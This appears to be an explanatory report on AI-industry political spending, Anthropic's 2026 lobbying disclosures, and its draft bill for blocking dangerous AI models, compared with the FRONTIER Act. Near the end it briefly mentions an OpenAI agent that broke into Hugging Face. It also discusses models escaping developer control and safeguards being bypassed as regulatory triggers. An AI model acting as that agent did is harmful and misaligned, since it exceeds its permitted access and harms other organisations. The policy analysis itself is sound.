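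Colorado is probably Public First's best case for having made a difference. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $599,445 against Evans, the sitting representative, apparently all of it after late October. But the Democrat who beat him, Manny Rutinel, had also received $977,000 of support in his primary from another super PAC focused on AI regulation, and nobody has shown that either sum decided the seat.

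### Why a win rate does not measure influence

Both networks had many more winners than this list of close races suggests. Most of the candidates that Leading the Future backed in the general election were in safe seats, and Gottheimer, whom Public First Action had praised in its advertisements, won a district that forecasters rated solidly Democratic. A group can raise its win rate by choosing candidates in safe seats.

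A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's side had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing campaigns. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it, so its win rate calls for the same caution.

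A group's win rate does not measure its effect on who sits in Congress. In a hypothetical example, one group backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, and its money does not change those chances. It can expect 19 wins, none of them due to its spending. Another group backs four candidates and raises each one's chance from 40% to 50%. It can expect only two wins, a win rate of 50%, but its spending raises the expected number of seats won by 0.4.

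Even a perfect estimate of seats gained would miss much of what the donors want, because money can also influence politicians who never face an advertisement. Alex Jacquez, a former aide to President Joe Biden, told Quartz that fear of attack might deter policymakers from positions that tech companies would find burdensome. A super PAC would not need to spend anything on the race of a legislator it had scared into silence.

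Public First Action is trying to do the opposite. Its co-founder, Brad Carson, promised in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". The $15 million spent on Bores could make that promise believable to other politicians, even though he lost. His race could also make them wary of attracting an $8 million campaign against themselves. Leading the Future's poor results in November may have weakened that threat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

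## What the lobbying disclosures show

Besides donating to Public First Action, Anthropic pays lobbyists to talk to lawmakers and officials. It reported spending $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Spending rose most sharply before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, in a quarter when it was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

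### How a quarterly report works

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive branch officials about federal laws, rules, policies and contracts. It also covers preparation for those contacts, including research a company does for them. Committee testimony, published articles and written answers to an official's request for specific information do not count as lobbying contacts. If the White House asked Anthropic for its edits to the secret testing framework, the company may not have had to treat them as lobbying contacts.

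A company with its own lobbyists reports a single estimate of its lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It fills in a separate page for each general subject, such as defence or energy, listing the specific issues, the bodies its lobbyists contacted and the lobbyists' names. It does not have to divide the money between issues or disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill.

Outside lobbying firms register separately for each client, as Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* for Anthropic shows. They report their fees as income, and under official guidance, the client also includes those fees in its own expenses. Adding the two reports together therefore counts the fees twice.

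The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put Anthropic's lobbying spending from 2023 to 2025 at just over $5.1 million. It seems to have added fees paid to outside firms to the totals in Anthropic's own reports. About $4.9 million of its figure was for 2024 and 2025, but Anthropic's reports for those years add up to only $3.85 million. The difference of about $1 million is close to what the newspaper's figures suggest Anthropic paid three outside firms in those two years.

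Companies can also choose among three methods for calculating their expenses. In its first-quarter report, Anthropic (2026) used Method A, which follows the lobbying act and so covers only federal lobbying. Method C follows a tax rule that also covers state lobbying and appeals to the public about legislation, so it can produce a larger total for the same federal work.

Under Method A, a report leaves out several kinds of spending that can influence policy:

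- donations to a nonprofit such as Public First Action;
- advertising, even when it urges viewers to call their representative about a bill;
- lobbying of state governments;
- research that the company did not prepare for use in meetings with officials.

Outside firms may also report some payments as non-lobbying income, typically for research, strategy and planning. Sludge's *Foreign Interests Are Paying Millions to a Trump-Linked Lobbying Firm* (2026) describes an investment fund that paid Ballard Partners $600,000 for lobbying in one quarter and another $600,000 for non-lobbying work in the next. Anthropic has also hired Ballard, but nothing in its reports suggests a similar arrangement.

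### Anthropic's spending since 2024

Anthropic registered its own lobbyists in March 2024. The figures below come from its reports. Legilist, a website that tracks lobbying, collected the figures up to March 2026.

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $220,000 | $250,000 | $720,000 |
| 2025 | $360,000 | $920,000 | $1,010,000 | $840,000 | $3,130,000 |
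| 2026 | $1,560,000 | $1,970,000 | About $2.4 million (estimate) | Report due in January | $3,530,000 in the first half |

Anthropic spent about $2.4 million on lobbying from July to September if its spending grew at the same rate as the combined spending of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. POGO found that the three companies together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23% more than in the previous one, but OpenAI or Nvidia could have accounted for most of the increase. The estimate uses POGO's growth rate rather than its totals because the totals probably count outside firms' fees twice. They imply that the companies spent about $6.1 million in the previous quarter, but the companies' own reports add up to only $4.42 million. The exact figure for Anthropic is in the report it had to file by 20 October.

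Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by 86% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and by 26% in the quarter after that. The larger increase came before both the June export controls and the announcement of Mythos Preview, so neither can explain it.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic was already building a bigger team. It hired three outside firms at the end of 2025 and three more in early 2026, according to an article carried by Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm. It also listed three new in-house lobbyists in the first quarter. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, cites lobbyists and political experts who similarly attributed the whole industry's spending to AI companies establishing a more permanent presence in Washington.

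Anthropic's lobbyists include people from both parties, although David Sacks has accused the company of hiring liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". Two of the three new lobbyists have Democratic backgrounds. Benjamin Merkel worked in President Biden's White House until January 2025, and Justin Maturo worked in Biden's Defense Department and then for a Democratic member of Congress. Jared Powell, who was already on the team, had been chief of staff to a Republican, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers. Among the outside firms, Republicans founded two of the earlier ones, two others are closer to Democrats, and Fierce assigned a former aide from President Trump's first White House to the account. A company seeking support from both parties would hire this way regardless of its policy agenda.

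### What Anthropic lobbied on in 2026

Anthropic's lobbying became broader as well as more expensive. The table compares the first-quarter report with the second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), which the company filed on 20 July, the day before it announced its second donation.

| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| General subjects | Computer industry, science and technology, defence | The same three, plus health, consumer safety, energy and labour |
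| Bills listed by number | 3 | 12 |
| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House | House, Senate, White House, Commerce Department, Treasury Department |
| Lobbyists listed | 7 | 7 |

Some of the issues in Anthropic's disclosures match the priorities it announced with its first donation. In both quarters it listed export controls, distillation, and AI "legislation, regulations and standards". In the second quarter it added cybersecurity and AI oversight, which fits the change in its public argument after Mythos.

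Anthropic also lobbied on issues that have little to do with safety rules, including energy infrastructure, AI in health care and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme. It listed bills on children's online safety and on the effects of AI on jobs as well. A rise in total spending therefore does not measure how hard the company pushed for regulation.

The entries are often too vague to show what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic did not mention preemption by name in either report, although it was central to the company's February priorities. Its lobbyists may have raised the subject under "legislation, regulations and standards", but that phrase would cover a request either for stronger state laws or for a federal law that replaced them. Digi.no described the leading AI companies as trying to limit regulation, while Anthropic publicly asks for more. Its disclosures are not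 specific enough to confirm either description.

"Export controls" is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic wants limits on chip exports to China, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models. The first-quarter report already listed "Export Controls and Distillation", so the phrase did not originally refer to the June controls. But the second-quarter report was the first to list Commerce among the bodies contacted, and that quarter included the whole 18-day episode. Axios linked that quarter's lobbying to the controls, and Anthropic's lobbyists probably did raise them. However, the department also handles chip exports, and the form does not show which issue each contact concerned.

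The second-quarter report also bears on the allegation by Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal that Anthropic and other companies objected to compulsory testing in May. Anthropic's lobbyists contacted the White House that quarter and listed AI oversight as an issue, which makes it slightly more plausible that the company discussed the plan. But the report does not mention the executive order or any position on it, and a lobbyist would have filled in the form the same way whether they asked for a stricter or a weaker order.

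The Treasury contacts are harder to explain. Anthropic listed them on its pages for the computer industry, science and defence, but not on the page for labour, so they probably did not concern the bills on jobs. They may have been about the testing programme, since Warren and Blumenthal later sent their questions about it to the Treasury.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the clearest case of the disclosures pointing to a particular commercial problem. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic then sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused to accept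 restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security danger.

Anthropic disclosed lobbying on this dispute in both quarters. One entry reads "Artificial Intelligence Procurement, DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy". DOW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. An acceptable use policy sets out what customers may do with a model. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) called these subjects the heart of the dispute.

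The company also raised the matter with the lawmakers who write the defence budget. Its first-quarter disclosure listed the annual defence bill and defence appropriations in connection with national security and the "DOW acceptable use policy". In the second quarter, the company added two bills on military AI, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, but did not say what it wanted from either.

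The disclosures do not list the Defense Department among the bodies contacted in either quarter. However, they cover only contacts by the company's lobbyists, and Dario Amodei is not one of the seven people Anthropic listed. Executives or lawyers could still have negotiated with the Pentagon while the lobbyists worked on Congress and the White House.

Anthropic could lose government business over the dispute, which gives it a reason to lobby that has little to do with restraining smaller rivals. A law limiting military uses of AI could protect the restrictions it wanted to put in its own contracts, and might also satisfy people who oppose autonomous weapons on principle. The company's commercial interest and its stated values are hard to separate here, because its refusal to drop the restrictions helped cause the commercial problem.

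The first-quarter increase fits the timing of the dispute, but the reports do not show how much of the $1.56 million Anthropic spent on it. Anthropic had hired Fierce by November 2025, and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* took effect on 17 December. Fierce listed AI safety, export controls and energy among its subjects, and Kountoupes listed the safety, development and use of AI. Neither firm listed military procurement, so Anthropic seems to have begun expanding its lobbying for broader reasons.

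### Comparison with other companies

Anthropic spent a moderate amount on lobbying compared with other technology companies in the second quarter of 2026. The amounts below come from Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Company | Lobbying, April–June 2026 | Change from January–March |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Down 15% |
| Amazon | $4.36 million | About the same |
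| Google | $3.57 million | Up 25% |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | Up 13% |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Up 26% |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Not given |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million | Up almost 18% |

The Next Web's headline is slightly misleading, because OpenAI spent $50,000 less than Nvidia, although Anthropic outspent Nvidia on its own. Lockheed Martin, the largest spender among defence contractors, reported $4.18 million, more than twice Anthropic's total.

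Issue One gives higher figures for Google's parent company Alphabet ($5.3 million) and Microsoft (about $3 million), possibly because it included subsidiaries that file their own reports. Its figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia match those in the table. The 11 companies and the trade associations it studied spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, and Anthropic accounted for about 8% of that.

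The gap between Anthropic and the largest companies has narrowed quickly. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025. That was almost six times as much as Anthropic spent. By the second quarter of 2026, Meta was spending three times as much. Nearly all of the change came from Anthropic spending more, since Meta spent about the same in both quarters.

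These totals probably understate how much Anthropic spends on AI policy compared with Meta, Google and Microsoft. Those companies also lobby on privacy, taxes, trade and many other subjects, while almost everything on Anthropic's reports concerns AI. If only a third of Meta's $5.99 million went on AI, for example, Meta and Anthropic spent about the same on it. Nobody can calculate the real proportion from the filings, because companies report only one total for all subjects.

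Larger companies outspent Anthropic on lobbying, which gives some support to its claim that supporters of regulation have less money. But Meta, Google and Microsoft do not oppose every rule that Anthropic supports. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, whose president helps to fund Leading the Future, spent much less than Anthropic on direct lobbying, and also spent less in the first quarter.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington's lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that antitrust had become a lobbying subject for the AI companies by the third quarter of 2026. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in the same quarter.

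### The $40 million and the $3.53 million

Anthropic reported $3.53 million in federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Its two donations to Public First Action totaled $40 million, about eleven times as much. The lobbying disclosures don't include those donations, so they cover only about 8% of the combined amount.

The ratio exaggerates the difference, though, because the second donation came in July and the lobbying figure stops in June. Two comparisons that use matching periods give smaller ratios:

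| Period | Donations | Lobbying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $20 million | $3.53 million | 5.7 to 1 |
| All of 2026, if lobbying stays at the second-quarter rate | $40 million | $7.47 million | 5.4 to 1 |

Even a five-to-one spending ratio does not mean that Anthropic valued public campaigning five times as much as access to officials. Lobbying mostly pays for people's time, and a company with seven lobbyists and several outside firms can attend only so many meetings, while advertising can absorb almost any amount of money. The cost of lobbying also does not show how much it achieves. Drafting a clause and persuading one committee member to adopt it might cost a few thousand dollars and matter more than a national advertising campaign. Anthropic gave congressional offices a whole draft bill, and the legal and staff costs of producing it were probably tiny compared with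 either donation.

The two amounts may also pay for some of the same work. Anthropic's terms appear to allow Public First Action to spend part of the $40 million on lobbyists. If it does, that money would pay for direct contact with Congress but would show up under Public First Action's name rather than in Anthropic's expenses.

An organisation that funds a lobbying effort must be listed on the registration form only if it contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and either takes part in the lobbying or largely supervises or controls it. Anthropic could therefore give $20 million to Public First Action, leave the lobbying decisions to the group, and not have to appear on the form.

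## The draft bill Anthropic gave to Congress

Anthropic's lobbying disclosures list the subjects its lobbyists raised, but not what they asked for. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with a small number of congressional offices is much more informative. Politico published the leaked draft on 16 October 2026, and within days several AI safety advocates attacked it as too weak. One was Alex Bores, whose campaign for Congress had benefited from advertising partly funded by Anthropic employees.

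The draft turned the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework into legal language. Congress already had a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft gave the government less control than the FRONTIER Act did over who evaluates AI models and made it harder to stop a dangerous model, but it was stricter on some other points.

### The Advanced AI Framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) divided the framework between duties for AI developers and public investment in resilience, such as stockpiles and hardened infrastructure. The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

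A developer would have to test its most capable models for these risks and publish three kinds of document:

- a safety framework, which explains how the company evaluates risks and names the officer responsible;
- a system card for each new model that is materially more capable than earlier ones or has weaker safeguards;
- a risk report at least every six months, which also covers substantially riskier models that the company uses only internally.

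The developer would also have to protect its models from theft by outsiders or its own staff, and report serious safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Fines for skipping an evaluation or failing to report an incident would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue.

Because Anthropic did not think a company's own tests were enough, the draft bill would require each developer to start regularly hiring an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's best models and publish a review, noting where it disagreed. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer. It suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common fund could pay them. It also suggested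 "exploring" a licensing system.

The framework was least definite about blocking models, which Anthropic called a difficult topic. Under one of the options it listed, an agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency could do this if the developer had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

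Anthropic also listed ways to prevent abuse of this power. The agency might have to sue for these penalties, and it might be forbidden to act on its own assessment of the risk. In an imminent emergency, provisional measures could take effect immediately and expire after a set period unless a court upheld them.

### From the framework to a bill

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what the company eventually wanted, partly because some of its ideas, such as a coordinated slowdown, were too new to turn into law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Cimino's statement and replies to it point by point.

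Anthropic last edited the leaked version on 29 September, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). The company confirmed on the day of the leak that it was circulating a draft (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). A spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

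Anthropic's draft bill was cautious about letting the government block models. The June framework had listed options that would have let an agency stop further releases when a developer skipped an evaluation, or act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the danger was imminent. The draft also left out the suggestion that an emergency measure could take effect before a court had ruled.

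### How the government could block a model

The Commerce Department would run the system. The account below draws on Politico's reporting on the draft and, for the court procedure, on Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

1. The developer hires an evaluator to assess its models and practices for catastrophic risk. Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves, and the developer they assess may pay them.
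2. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours.
3. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it petitions a federal court. It has to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings.
4. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.
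5. If the judge agrees with Commerce, the court can halt the model for 45 days.

The risk must also be large enough. The draft set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and limited the causes that count to three. Cimino said Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law. California's AI transparency law, SB 53, counts harm from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

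- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

A model could therefore do great harm without meeting the test. If a model's bad medical advice killed 60 people in 60 separate cases, for example, the deaths would not come from a single incident or from any of the three causes.

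#### A hypothetical model

A developer releases a model on 1 March. On 2 March, its evaluator finds that ordinary users can bypass the safeguards and get expert help making a pathogen that could kill thousands. The possible harm is far above the threshold, and help with a biological weapon is one of the qualifying causes.

The evaluator has until 5 March to report the risk. Commerce then takes a week to prepare its petition, and the judge takes another week to decide. In court, the developer points out that hospitals use the model and says each day offline would cost it $50 million. The judge must consider both kinds of harm, but still sides with Commerce on 19 March. By then, the model has been available for 17 days since the evaluator discovered the risk. The court's order can keep it off the market until 3 May.

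The two weeks for Commerce and the court are assumptions. A federal judge can act much faster in an emergency, and Cimino said Anthropic wanted the court to do so. The developer could also withdraw the model voluntarily on 2 March. The procedure matters most when a company refuses to do that, and that company would probably also contest the case in court.

### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues, two from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. According to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill began as part of a much broader proposal, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan released that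 269-page discussion draft on 4 June.

The table compares Anthropic's draft with the text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the evaluator | The developer | The developer |
| Evaluator standards | Evaluators certify themselves | Commerce licenses evaluators and can revoke a licence |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
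| Who can stop a model | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Length of the first order | 45 days | Up to 45 days, after which 90-day orders can follow |
| When a court is involved | Before the model is blocked | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Commerce's power to set standards | None for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | Must issue rules within 180 days |
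| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removed | Not listed among the powers removed |

The two bills have more in common than the criticism of Anthropic suggests. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 50-person and $1 billion threshold, and its list of causes is similar to California's. It also has the developer hire its own evaluator. The bills differ mainly on who checks the evaluators and whether a model stays available while a court considers the case.

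### Evaluators without a licence

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. For example, one evaluator might charge $5 million and spend three months looking for dangerous abilities, while another charges $500,000 and finishes in two weeks. If both satisfy the law, a developer in a hurry has good reason to choose the second, and careful evaluators lose business unless they become less careful.

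The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by licensing evaluators. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, and Commerce must find every part of the plan adequate. Commerce must revoke the licence if a model that the evaluator has verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The evaluator still has a reason to report problems, because it can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

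The June discussion draft already provided for licensed evaluators, but the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would have issued the licences, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue them. The bill still requires audits at least every six months and protects evaluators from lawsuits, as the June draft did, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

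Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification of AI, praised the bill for licensing competing evaluators and letting them improve their methods, since a method written into the statute could soon be obsolete. But a licensed evaluator would still depend on the developer for its income, and it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless it committed wilful misconduct. Its main reason to be strict would be the fear of losing its licence, so licensing would keep evaluators strict only if Commerce were willing to revoke licences.

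In June, Anthropic had described a better approach, in which evaluators would be assigned at random and paid from a common fund. Developers could not then choose a lenient evaluator, and evaluators would not have to worry about losing a client. Both bills let the developer choose its evaluator. Anthropic's draft also omits licensing, so it has almost nothing to prevent the evaluator shopping that the company had warned about.

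This omission supports the objection to letting a regulated company write its own rules. The draft requires evaluations but leaves out what would make them hard to pass. The omission does not prove that Anthropic was trying to save itself trouble. The company had only proposed exploring licensing, which could delay evaluations because few firms are qualified to do them. But a lawmaker who read only the draft would not have known that Anthropic had suggested stronger options.

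### Who can stop a model, and when

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary decision that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too close to allow time for it.

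Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would again report on the hypothetical model by 5 March, but the Secretary could stop the model that day, two weeks earlier than in the example under Anthropic's draft. The developer would have until 15 March to request a hearing. The Secretary, or an official acting for the Secretary, would then have to rule within 30 days. A final order could follow, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding.

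The developer could ask the federal district court in Washington to overturn the order only at that stage, unless it had a constitutional claim. The judge would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether it was the best decision. The developer might therefore wait about 40 days before any judge looked at the evidence. At Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, 45 days without sales would cost about $8 billion, although an order against one model would usually cost less.

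The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that a Secretary could use the FRONTIER Act to punish a company that had displeased the president, and the company might win in court only after its customers had left. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection from abuse, but he accepted that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared Anthropic's procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

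Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, rejected the comparison because a mistake with advanced AI could be catastrophic and impossible to undo. He added that even workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. He thought the government should take a dangerous model offline first and then give the developer a quick way to challenge the decision in court.

That is close to one of Anthropic's options from June, under which a provisional measure would take effect at once and then lapse unless a court upheld it. This seems better than either bill because it would remove the hypothetical model on 5 March, as the FRONTIER Act could, while an early deadline for court approval would spare the developer a long wait for a judge. In a published answer on blocking, Cimino defended the need for a court but did not explain why Anthropic had dropped this option.

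#### The judge's instructions

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it required the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available.

This criticism may be slightly overstated. Commerce could not bring a case without evidence of an imminent catastrophe, so the judge would already know the danger of leaving the model available. Federal judges also normally consider the harm to both sides before issuing an emergency order. Still, a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress deliberately listed only one kind of harm. Adding a sentence to the bill that requires the judge to weigh both would remove the doubt.

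The FRONTIER Act also addresses benefits, but at a different stage, by directing evaluators to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Once the Secretary finds that the risk is catastrophic and imminent, the bill does not require any further weighing of the developer's losses.

The rule against deference matters more, because judges in most cases about technical regulation give some weight to the agency's expertise. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge with no background in AI would have to decide independently whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the developer would have the best-informed witnesses. Mowshowitz pointed out that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator missed the danger or played it down, Commerce would have little evidence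 to show the court.

#### Whether Anthropic was protecting itself

Hashim thought the draft clearly came from a company that had been targeted by "a capricious executive branch" and now wanted to protect itself. Mowshowitz similarly thought Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

The timing only partly supports them. Anthropic's most obvious reason to want protection is the export control directive of 12 June. But it had presented its framework to Congress on 10 June, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026), and the framework already included making the agency go to court. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (Fudan University, 2026) also puts the proposals before the controls. The company was already in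 dispute with the Pentagon, so it had some reason to distrust the executive branch. The controls may explain why it later chose the most cautious of its June options.

The draft would have protected Anthropic less than this reading implies. Cimino said the draft did not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. A government in a hurry could have ignored the new court procedure and sent another letter like the one of 12 June. The FRONTIER Act gives developers more protection because it makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can sue if an official tries another way. The government could still try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason for the restriction.

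A slow blocking procedure would help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. It is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to hold back its rivals, but better evidence that the company wrote rules large developers in general could accept.

### A law that Commerce could not update

Hashim's other main complaint was that the draft was too rigid. It never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If those parts of the law became outdated, Congress would have to amend them. Hashim found this indefensible for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help as soon as next year.

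The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, and makes it review them at least once a year. The department must also set rules for licensing evaluators and minimum requirements for their assessments. So if researchers found that a common safety test missed a new kind of attack, the department could require a better test without a vote in Congress.

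With rigid rules, companies know what the law requires, and a hostile or careless official cannot change it. Anthropic's June framework asked for limits on agency discretion for this reason. But the framework also called for an annual review of which developers the law covers and suggested that agency rules could keep other guidance current. The draft dropped much of that flexibility and also prevented states from filling the gaps. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that could change over time.

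### What would happen to state laws

Both bills would override the parts of state laws that deal specifically with catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, but would leave states free to protect children from AI. The FRONTIER Act would override state law only on outside audits, reports of safety incidents, and what developers disclose about catastrophic risks. It would also let states regulate people and businesses that use AI, and their own governments' use of it.

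The June discussion draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date, so states would permanently lose their powers over transparency rules.

Anthropic's draft mostly followed the same approach, but it also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. He has a good case at the state level, where the draft would replace one route with a difficult federal one. But at the federal level, the draft would add a route and keep the existing ones, so the overall effect would depend on whether a state was ever likely to act before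 the federal government did.

The draft also seems to fall short of a condition Anthropic had set. In June, the company told Congress not to override state laws unless a federal law met or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". The draft had no evaluator licensing, no random assignment and no emergency measures ahead of a court ruling. Anthropic could reply that it had presented these as options, so leaving some out did not break its condition. But a condition that Congress could meet while omitting all of them would not protect the states much.

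Cimino defended limited preemption as a trade in which states would give up some powers in return for national rules that were generally stronger and broader than the laws they could pass themselves. He said the draft kept state liability and whistleblower laws and resolved unclear cases in favour of the states. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill that placed no limits on regulation. This is a reasonable account of how bills pass, but it suggests Anthropic had started to compromise before negotiations began. Mowshowitz objected that the draft was nowhere near the "very strong" federal standard that Anthropic said it wanted in exchange for preemption.

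### Whether the harm threshold is too high

Cimino defended the threshold on the grounds that California already used it. But California wrote it for a transparency law, where it defines which risks a company must describe publicly. A company can easily describe a risk that later turns out to be small. In Anthropic's draft, the same threshold determines when the government may ask a court to intervene, so setting it too high leaves a dangerous model available.

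California's list of causes also doesn't fully cover the dangers Anthropic has warned about with Claude Mythos. It includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not expert help to a human hacker who directs the attack. In July, three months after unveiling Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced its second donation to Public First Action and stressed the danger of such a model in the wrong hands. The FRONTIER Act covers expert help to hackers by adding cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon that count, as long as the help is not publicly available.

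Mowshowitz thought recent incidents had strengthened the case for a lower threshold, and mentioned the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July. That incident caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The government could still have argued that an agent able to escape and attack another company might cause far more harm next time, because the test covers future risk as well as past damage. But it would have had to convince a judge that the larger harm was imminent. With a lower threshold, the government could have relied more on what the agent had already done.

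Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same numbers and also allows an emergency order only when a risk is imminent.

### Where Anthropic's proposals are stronger

Hashim recognised that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good rules on how companies secure their models, and it dealt with models that escape containment and the risks of AI systems automating AI research.

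The FRONTIER Act is weak on security, and stopping a company from selling a dangerous model does little good if someone has already stolen a copy. A developer must publish information about how it protects its models from unauthorised changes or transfer, and Commerce can set minimum requirements for its security plan. The bill itself does not require regular attempts to break into the company's systems or protection against disloyal staff, though Anthropic's June framework called for both.

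Automated AI research could make other risks grow faster than evaluators can assess them. The FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and the Secretary can restrict such use or halt development. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention AI research, so officials would have to connect the research to a weapon, an unsupervised attack or crime, or an escape from control.

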